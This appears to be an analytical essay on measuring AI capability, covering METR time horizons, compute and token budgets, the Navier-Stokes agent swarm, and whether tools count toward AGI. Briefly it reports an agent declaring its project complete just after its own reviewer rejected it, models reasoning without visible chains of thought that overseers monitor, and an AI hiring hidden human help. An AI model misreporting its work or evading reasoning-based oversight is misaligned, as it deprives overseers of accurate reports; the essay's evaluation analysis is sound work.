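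Measured time horizons also depend on how failed human attempts are treated. If three people finish a task in two hours and three others give up after five, two hours is too low an estimate of how long the task takes. Accounting for failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor raises or lowers the whole trend without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests this could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but could not test it without more data from METR. The estimated rate of progress is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, but a claim that AI has crossed a particular threshold depends on a single horizon.

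### Whether equal steps on the scale are equal

Charts of time horizons usually have a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks as large as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's formula similarly assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a given agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on results from 26 models. They estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for AI and let the relation between difficulty and human time take any shape in which difficulty never fell as human time rose.

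Task difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range, but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model that could do 2-minute tasks needed little further improvement to do many 30-minute ones. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by fitting it on some families of tasks and predicting results on the others. It did better than a version of METR's formula on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which date from the GPT-4 period, and for some of these the new estimate fell outside METR's confidence interval. The two methods nearly agreed for the strongest models, so the criticism affects the history of the trend more than it affects current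 horizons.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into human time, and after rescaling found it almost identical to METR's horizons. So METR's numbers may measure ability well even where they are slightly wrong as lengths of time. Those errors could matter more for longer tasks, because difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours, where METR's suite ended. A future jump from one week to ten could be much easier or much harder than it looks on the chart.

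Outside software, the time a task takes humans may poorly predict how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time had little relation to AI's success at understanding videos, and a similar result by Mertens and colleagues for a broad range of paid work. In such fields, a time horizon would reveal little about which tasks an agent can do.

### Tasks that need judgement

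METR's standard tasks are less messy than most work. Its staff rated them on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the average score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

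In 2026 METR began to rely more on tasks without a simple right answer. Its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 lists two of these (METR, 2026). In one, called Sunlight, an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. The other tests reasoning about conceptual arguments. Such tasks can expose weaknesses that the standard suite misses. On an open-ended research task, METR saw Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information, even though it had solved software problems that no public model had solved before.

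On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

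In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to assess. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The same article quotes a milder verdict from METR, that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both accounts can be true if a design can clear the bar without being good enough for METR's staff to use. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

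A plausible cause of the unevenness is that developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works well in mathematics and coding because a program can check the result. A good choice of research topic is harder to reward because nobody may know for months whether it was good. This also makes progress harder to measure, and Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain difficult to establish. In its most recent assessments, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, but only "on verifiable tasks".

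In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmark time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google released about tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's numbers imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

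The size of the gap is uncertain. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than using METR measurements. Some real requests may also be impossible for anyone to carry out, an objection Naam addresses in an addendum. If a quarter of requests were impossible, no agent could reach 80% overall. Still, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, which agrees with the direction of the gap.

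### What a horizon does not mean

METR cautions that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would build it in stages.

A model with a two-hour horizon can't do everything a person can do in two hours. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, a wider range than the gap between software and visual work.

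An eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could take over every job with an eight-hour day. The measure compares AI with people new to a project, and most jobs also involve working with others and producing results that software can't grade. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

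## How much time, computing and money the machine may use

A machine and a person can need very different amounts of time for the same task. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built by Epoch AI and METR, an agent has to recreate a whole program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and the best versions failed only one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The original program is public, so Opus may have seen its code in training, although models also rebuilt programs they showed no sign of having memorised.

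The machine's budget has at least five parts: elapsed time, tokens, money, attempts, and copies running at once. Ten copies working for one hour cost about as much as one copy working for ten hours. They finish sooner, but can't build on each other's findings unless the scaffold passes messages between them. An agent also uses memory on its host computer. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, compared two agents, OpenClaw and NanoBot, on 23 prompts. Each fully completed 26% of them, but OpenClaw typically took three times as long and used 19 times as much memory at its peak.

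A run can stop well short of its budget, so *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) reports each success rate along with the tokens and money the model actually used.

### Four rules for a fair contest

Suppose a job takes a skilled programmer eight hours, at the $50 to $100 an hour that METR pays its testers. A fair contest could limit the machine in any of these ways:

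| Rule | What the machine may use | Whom the rule favours |
|---|---|---|
| Equal time | Eight hours, with any number of copies | Machines, which write fast and can work in parallel |
| Equal cost | $400 to $800 of computing | Machines wherever tokens are cheap compared with wages |
| Equal actions | As many moves or experiments as the person, with free thinking in between | People, who can often learn from a few tries |
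| No limit | Whatever its owner will pay for | Machines with rich owners |

Exams give machines and people the same amount of time. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports that in 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad within the contestants' four and a half hours. Under the same time limit, a company could still get a better score by paying to run more copies of the model.

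Giving Opus 4.7 the same budget as a human engineer would have allowed it far more computing than it used. At METR's rates, 2 to 17 weeks of an engineer's time costs between $4,000 and $68,000, enough for about 16 to 270 runs at $251 each. This rule suits an employer, but the result depends on wages and token prices. A model could fail one year and pass the next without improving, because computing had become cheaper.

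ARC Prize comes close to giving humans and machines the same number of actions in its puzzle games, because it counts moves and ignores thinking time. This rule makes sense where actions are scarce or hard to undo, as in laboratory work. Ngo's t-AGI sets no limit on what the machine may use. That is reasonable for judging whether a machine could do something dangerous, since a government might pay far more to run it than an employer would.

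### Ahead at two hours, behind at 32

METR's RE-Bench, published in November 2024, compared agents with human experts in machine learning research, giving both the same amount of time. Kwa and colleagues explain that METR gave people a fixed eight hours and told them to score as high as they could, rather than timing them until they reached a goal.

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) reports that the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when each had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when each had 32 hours. Each person worked for eight hours, so the 32 hours must combine several attempts, and the result doesn't show what one expert would do with four days on the same problem. The experts could also use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. The agents had an advantage in reading, taking in 29 million tokens on average, as *BixBench3*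 (2026) notes.

Other evidence from the period fits this pattern. In *ALE-Bench* (2025), models typically did better in short programming contests than in long ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reported that by mid-2025 the best systems matched experts on RE-Bench with time limits of up to about four hours.

### Later models with longer budgets

By late 2026 the best model could beat experts over a longer period, at least on research problems with quick feedback. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 24 experts and 20 models on eight machine learning problems. Each person or model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. A run ended after 40 hours of computing on one graphics chip or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first. At least two people attempted each problem, and the best attempt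 set the human standard. Claude Opus 5.5 reached comparable scores 2.3 times as fast in chip time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost.

These limits combine equal time with something like equal actions. They restrict experiments, but not the number of tokens the model can use to think about them. Jaffe and Sherburn caution that a multiplier of two means finishing in half the time on the same chip, not in the same time with half the chips. A longer run lets the researcher learn from more rounds of results, while extra chips only allow more experiments in each round. The choice of measure also affects the apparent rate of progress. Since December 2025 the speed multiplier has doubled about every three months, but the models' final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

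Agents do better with extra time on some tasks because they have to try things to find out whether they work. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents must write training tasks of suitable difficulty for another model. Raising the time limit from 45 minutes to three hours nearly tripled Kimi K3's score, from 0.184 to 0.541, because the agent could test its drafts on the other model and adjust them.

Extra time can also reverse a ranking. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) gave two models 12 hours to improve a program that plays a dungeon game. After two hours, GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 9.3 to 7.9. By the end, Opus had reached 17.1 and GPT-5.4 only 9.9.

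A longer budget may only let an agent pursue a bad plan further. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) includes a task on estimating redshift, the stretching of light from distant galaxies. Without extra information about the task, agents' average score fell from −0.43 to −0.71 when they had a longer budget, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With a description of the interface, the longer budget improved their score from −0.61 to −0.38.

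Agents don't always use all the time and money they are given. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research runs that ended with more than half the money for model calls unspent. One agent declared its project complete seven hours early, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected its paper. *Into the Unknown* (2026) compared nine agents and found no sign that longer runs produced better research, though this may be because the slowest agents were also among the weakest.

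Telling an agent its time limit can affect its result. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) ran one agent with different time limits and nearly identical instructions. The agent's performance after the same number of hours varied a good deal with the limit it was given, apparently because it divided its time differently between exploring and refining. An agent's score two hours into a long run is therefore a poor substitute for its score on a two-hour test.

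### How success grows with the token budget

Many testers limit tokens rather than hours. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much such a limit matters. On AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, raising only the token limit, from 2.5 million to 50 million, lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the trend in time horizons over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

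A fixed limit mostly affects long tasks, because agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. AISI found that the tokens needed grow roughly as a power of human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so doubling the human time raises the tokens needed by 62% to 100%. Most models' exponents were also below 1 on the puzzles in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, so their costs rose more slowly than human time.

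AISI set a low limit because without it, models passed so many tasks that nobody could calculate a horizon. On longer simulated attacks, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

In other fields the gains range from large to negligible. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models far more tokens than testers usually allow.

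| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
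| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the limits were already generous. On HealthBench, by contrast, even 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. This is plausible, but *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model gained almost nothing from more tokens on Cybench, a set of hacking problems that an agent can check. In such cases, the model may lack an ability that the task requires.

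### One success or success every time

Succeeding every time can be far harder than succeeding once. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem needs 44 independent attempts to have a 99% chance of at least one success. To have a 99% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, it would have to succeed on 99.9% of attempts.

A mathematician with a proof checker can discard failed attempts and needs only one valid proof, but a taxi passenger needs every ride to go well. Salman and colleagues use the word "reliability" only for results from repeated attempts under fixed conditions, because one success doesn't show whether an agent would succeed again.

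Feedback can make repeated attempts much more useful. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models resubmit answers added 25 points when they learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they didn't. Even the lower figure comes from generous scoring, which counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct. When only the first or last answer counted, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

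A tester can use a fixed number of tokens for one long attempt or divide them among several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt with ten that shared the same token total, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. Splitting the tokens raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. Three of the newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored lower on FrontierMath with ten attempts than with one.

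### Answering without written reasoning

At the opposite extreme, a tester can allow a model no tokens for thinking. The *Think Fast* tests require an answer without a chain of thought, and in 31 of the 37 benchmarks used for GPT-6 Astra the answer is a single token. Researchers then calculate a time horizon from how long people take on the same questions. GPT-5.5's 50% horizon was about three minutes. In September 2026, the researchers who tested Astra estimated that its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes.

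Astra's estimate depends heavily on an assumption about longer tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the set, like METR's, had too few long tasks for such a strong model. A curve fitted to the short-answer results gave a horizon of two and a half hours, with no upper limit on the confidence interval. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Removing the benchmarks on which all of Astra's scores were about the same gave 9 minutes instead.

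One critic replied that Astra might well pass about half of new tasks in the range of two to four hours. He thought it had no well-defined horizon of this kind, but that if it did, the horizon would probably be longer than eight minutes. The results for separate benchmarks support his doubts about a single figure. They range from about 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for judging from an agent's actions whether it is attempting sabotage.

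A model still does some computing on a test that doesn't let it write out its reasoning. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by 12 percentage points. The numbers contained no hints, but they gave the model more tokens to process before it answered. How much a model can work out without writing its reasoning matters for safety, because developers watch for bad intentions partly by reading that reasoning.

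### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. By then, the agents had exchanged 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. Astra then took 17 hours to convert the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

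The system that solved the problem was a large team of agents with human managers and a company's computers, so it would be misleading to credit one model alone. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups and moved agents over from other problems when this one looked promising. They also supplied the agents' own earlier solution to the related Euler equations, passed useful ideas between groups, and switched to a newer version of the model partway through. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

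The effort can look enormous or modest beside a human research group's. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they worked for 880,000 agent-hours, which would take ten people 44 years at 2,000 hours a year each. The true total may be lower, because staff moved agents in along the way. But each agent wrote about 110,000 words an hour on average, which no mathematician could do.

Measuring the budget in money gives a different result. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million, excluding the cost of the text that the agents read. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev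 and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites an outside guess that the computing cost OpenAI itself only about $1 million.

| Measure of the effort | Amount | What it would mean for a group of ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 88 hours | About two weeks of work |
| OpenAI's own cost (outside guess) | $1 million | 6 to 12 months' pay |
| Output tokens at Astra's public price | $6.5 million | 3 to 6½ years' pay |
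| Agent-hours | 880,000 | 44 years of work |

The pay figures use METR's hourly rates, and a group of leading mathematicians might cost more. For a real comparison, Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked for about a year, also using AI (Claude and Codex). By mid-August they had proved a similar result for the Euler equations with an outside force. OpenAI's effort began after rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and the rumours may have helped by suggesting that the problems were within reach.

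Agent-hours also don't show how the work was divided. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models AI researchers who work in parallel as duplicating some of each other's work, so doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress. If the rate rose with the square root of effort, for example, 10,000 agents would be only 100 times as fast as one. The paper also argues that adding more first-year computer science students would not always be enough to outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Some problems may require an idea that none of the students would have.

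Much smaller teams have also produced important mathematics. OpenAI's solution for the Euler equations took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours, which is two and a half years of work for one person. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude, using about sixty helper agents, wrote 31 million tokens of mathematics on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function. That was less than a four-thousandth of the tokens in the Navier–Stokes run. As Gusev and Bernal Neira recount, Claude raised the share of zeros proved to lie where the hypothesis puts them from about 42% to more than 66%. A claim that AI can do research mathematics could refer to a large team or a small one, and a reader could tell which from the number of agents.

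## Whether tools count as part of the system

The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Mathematicians have computers and libraries too, so it would be odd to deny the agents credit for that reason. But a language model that wins at chess by passing every position to a chess program hasn't shown that it can play chess. A definition of AGI has to deal with both cases.

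Someone who wants to count tools as part of the system could argue:

1. An employer who judges whether a person can do a job allows the usual equipment, such as a notebook or a computer.
2. An accountant who relies on a spreadsheet is still an accountant.
3. A claim of AGI compares a machine with people, and the comparison is fair only if the same rule applies to both.
4. The machine's tools should therefore count as part of the machine.

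An opponent could reply:

1. A machine with general intelligence must cope with tasks that nobody prepared it for.
2. A tool can do the work of an ability that the machine lacks, so the machine scores as well as if it had the ability.
3. No tool suits every task, so the gap will show on some new ones.
4. A test that allows tools can therefore pass a machine that isn't general.

The argument for counting tools as part of the system is weakest at step 3, because one tool can do different things for different users. A calculator saves an accountant time on sums they could do by hand, but a model that can't multiply depends on it completely. The strength of the argument against counting tools depends on how often they are missing or unsuitable. If a machine can always reach a search engine, its poor memory for facts may rarely matter.

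Some people would also count tools that nobody has built yet. They think current models already have the raw intelligence for AGI and only need the right scaffolding. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd replies that some of the models' shortcomings look like gaps in raw skill, and that even if they aren't, AGI doesn't exist until somebody has built the scaffolding.

### A definition based on human intelligence tests

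*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case against counting tools. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. This standard is demanding because a score of 100% requires mastery of every area tested, which a college degree doesn't guarantee.

Hendrycks and colleagues based their tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists derived the theory from more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that the theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities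 such as touch and coordination and arranged the rest into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition problem in algebra | 4% | 10% |
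| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a short story two days later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech recorded in a noisy room | 0% | 6% |
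| Speed | Say quickly which of two numbers is larger | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Much stronger models have appeared since, but in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model* took its scores from the same table. Todd expected GPT-5.4 with an agent scaffold to beat 57%, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% in every domain. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

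The two sides dispute whether the better memory that Todd expected should count. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term *capability contortion* for a workaround in which a strength in one area compensates for a weakness in another. For example, a model with no long-term memory can keep everything in a long context window. This takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and doesn't work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

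Search is another such workaround. A model that looks facts up makes them up less often, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that search hides two separate weaknesses: the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no lasting store of its own experiences that it can update. A web search can't retrieve those experiences, such as what a user told the model in an earlier conversation.

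### What the rules on tools cost GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues allow tools in some tests but not others. They turn tools off when testing common sense, arithmetic, short-term memory for text, long-term memory storage and hallucination (inventing facts). They turn search on for current affairs, presumably because a model can't learn who is president today from training that ended last year. They also let the model generate pictures directly, though they acknowledge that people often need tools to show others a complicated mental image.

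Tests with tools turned off accounted for only 14 of the 43 points GPT-5 lost, 10 for memory storage and 4 for hallucination. If tools had solved both problems completely, GPT-5 would have scored 71%. The rules made no difference in common sense, arithmetic and short-term memory for text, where it already had full marks. Most of the other 29 points were for vision, hearing, speed, and short-term memory for sounds and pictures. Other tools, such as a separate program for recognising objects, might have recovered some of those.

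To earn the four points for the hallucination test, a model must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in a set called SimpleQA, without using search. According to Khoja and Hiscott, GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30%. Anthropic's Claude models did much better, so Khoja and Hiscott thought ordinary research would probably solve the problem, but they expected long-term memory to need a breakthrough.

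The case against tools assumes that a hidden weakness will show up on new tasks, but the definition doesn't test this. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing its ten domains in advance, which stops a company from picking only the tests its system passes, but notes that it doesn't require abilities to carry over to new conditions. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that a score can describe how a model did on a test without predicting anything else. When researchers ranked language models by their scores on psychological tests made for people, the ranking didn't match the models' behaviour on related tasks. A memory score measured without tools may therefore be accurate but reveal little about how well the system would do a job.

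### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a more radical case for tools, counting them as part of the mind, in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. More generally, they argue that if we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

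If they are right, the notebook can't be hiding Otto's lack of a memory, because it is part of his memory. This undermines step 2 of the case against tools, but only for some tools. The notebook qualifies because Otto always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without checking. A file of notes that an agent writes and reads at the start of every session might also qualify. A web search is a weaker candidate, because the pages change and a careful user should check them.

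The principle also raises a difficulty for Hendrycks and colleagues. They suggest that long-term memory could be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A notes file that worked equally well would probably break their rule against external tools. It's hard to see why the location of the memory should matter if the module and the file let the system remember the same things.

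One could object that depending on a notebook doesn't make it part of your mind, any more than depending on a rope makes it part of a climber's body. An AGI threshold can avoid this dispute by testing for what memory does that a notebook doesn't. Inga may notice at once that a new fact contradicts something she learned last year, while Otto will notice only if he happens to open his notebook to the right page. A test that includes such contradictions would show whether an agent's notes function as memory.

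### A remote worker's computer

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) proposes giving machines and people the same equipment. In his *Turing-AGI test*, the subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls and receiving feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

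Ng named the Turing-AGI test after Alan Turing's, in which a machine has to pass for a person in a text conversation. In the Loebner Prize, a competition based on Turing's idea, programs needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges. Ng also criticises benchmarks with fixed questions, because companies end up tuning their models to them. In the Turing-AGI test, neither the AI nor the person knows the task in advance.

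This secrecy addresses part of the worry about tools, since nobody can install a special program for a job they don't know about. The test is worse at exposing weak long-term memory. Khoja and Hiscott say that a long context window is an impractical substitute for such memory over weeks or months, so an agent might finish a job lasting a few days without revealing the problem. Passing on one job is also weak evidence of generality, since a system that succeeds as a call-centre operator could fail as a bookkeeper. The judge would therefore have to set many different jobs.

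Even when the human and the model have the same tools, the result depends on which ones. A reader of Todd's post points out that a human expert is far better at mathematics with pencil and paper than without, and better still with Mathematica, a program that does algebra and calculus. A model could beat a mathematician who has no paper and lose to the same mathematician with Mathematica. Ng's choice of an ordinary office computer suits a claim about office work, but testing a claim about scientific research would also require laboratory software.

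### Taking the tools away by degrees

*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) suggests testing one system under three conditions. In the first test, the system has all its usual tools. In the second, its resources are degraded. For example, 30% of the entries in its search database might be missing or corrupted, or its context window might be only 20% of the usual length. In the third, it has a fresh session with minimal context and no search or other tools.

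Reynolds distinguishes tools that improve an ability the system already has from tools that replace a missing one. He calls the first *compensation* and the second *contortion*, a term from Hendrycks and colleagues. His example compares two systems on retrieving facts, using scores he made up to illustrate the idea.

| Condition | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Full tools | 80% | 80% |
| Degraded tools | 45% | 70% |
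| No tools | 20% | 65% |

System B loses 10 points and then 5. Reynolds would call its tools compensatory because both losses are below 20 points. System A loses 35 points at the first step, more than the 30 that would mark a contortion. A loss of 25 points would fit neither description.

Reynolds also checks whether a system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses across the ten domains. He takes the correlation r between its scores before and after a change in tools, and converts it to an index, (1 + r)/2. A value above 0.7 is one sign of compensation. But the index can stay high even when a single ability collapses. In a sample profile from Reynolds, memory retrieval scores 50 out of 100. If that fell to 20 and the other nine scores stayed the same, the index would still be 0.96, so the fall in the retrieval score itself is much more informative.

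Reynolds would base a system's official score on the tests with few or poor tools. A system that scores 90% with contorted tools and 45% without them would count as only 45% capable. The rule gives strange results when applied to people. Most adults can multiply two eight-digit numbers on paper, but hardly any can do it in their heads. By his thresholds, paper would count as a contortion, although nobody doubts that these people can multiply. Reynolds replies in effect that people who lose their tools can still function, only less efficiently. That is true of a shopper without a calculator, but not of Otto without his notebook.

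Shortening the context window causes a different problem. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the window as the model's working memory, so cutting it to a fifth may be closer to impairing the model than to removing a tool. The results would still be useful to a company that wants to know what happens when its database fails, but they would be harder to interpret as a measure of intelligence.

### Comparing two scores

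Scores with and without tools are more informative together than separately if they come from the same model and the same questions. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC Prize's puzzle games are close to such a pair, but the two setups differed in what the model could remember, not in its tools. The technology writer 吴 (2026) argues in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would count as AGI really arriving?") that the higher score wasn't cheating, because memory, tools and scaffolding can all be part of an intelligent system. But the higher score measures a complete, specially optimised system, while the lower one comes closer to measuring the model alone.

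A tester can give a model Humanity's Last Exam with search on and off and compare the scores. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) describes 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, written so that a quick internet search won't answer them. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record at 48.4%. Search could still help a model find a formula or check a step, so a higher score with search wouldn't mean the model had simply copied answers.

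The difference between two such scores also shows only the tool's net effect. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly without search and 50 with it. Search may have corrected 10 wrong answers, or it may have corrected 20 and misled the model on 10 questions it would have got right. A tester would need the results for each question to tell which had happened.

### Four hard cases

Whether to allow a particular tool depends on how much of the claimed ability the machine still has to supply.

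Hendrycks and colleagues turn tools off for two kinds of arithmetic. The first is bare calculation, such as 2,405 times 61, which a calculator could do entirely. The second is word problems. In one, Janet has 22 green pens and 10 yellow ones, then buys six bags of nine blue pens and two bags of six red ones. A calculator can produce the total, 98, only after someone has worked out that the sum is 22 + 10 + 6 × 9 + 2 × 6. It would be reasonable to allow the calculator for a claim about solving everyday problems, but not for a claim about multiplication.

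One of the questions on hallucination is about the strategy that won Napoleon his South African campaign, which never took place. A model with a search engine may discover this, and most users would be satisfied. But only a test without search shows whether the model can recognise the limits of its own knowledge, which matters when the answer is private or unpublished.

If the tool is a chess program, the model only has to pass on the moves. Giving its human opponent the same program wouldn't make the match more informative, because the two sides would play equally well. The combined system can win at chess, but this is almost no evidence of general intelligence. Success at a new game that nobody has written a program for would be better evidence, as would a chess program that the model wrote itself.

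Human help is the hardest kind to allow, because the helper already has the general intelligence that the test is meant to detect. With Zoom and an internet connection, an AI taking Ng's test could hire a freelancer to answer its calls. Few employers would accept that from a new recruit. But employees routinely ask colleagues for advice, so banning all human contact would make the test harder for the AI than the job is for them. A sensible rule would allow the questions that a new employee might ask a supervisor, and require any other human work to be reported alongside the result. If an AI finishes a 40-hour job with ten hours of human help, it has saved at most 30 hours of work, and its owner shouldn't claim that it did the job alone.

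## The same model with and without scaffolding

Astra's two scores come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that ARC Prize launched in March 2026. Testers have since run several other models on it with different scaffolds, so there is an unusual amount of evidence about how much a scaffold can change a score.

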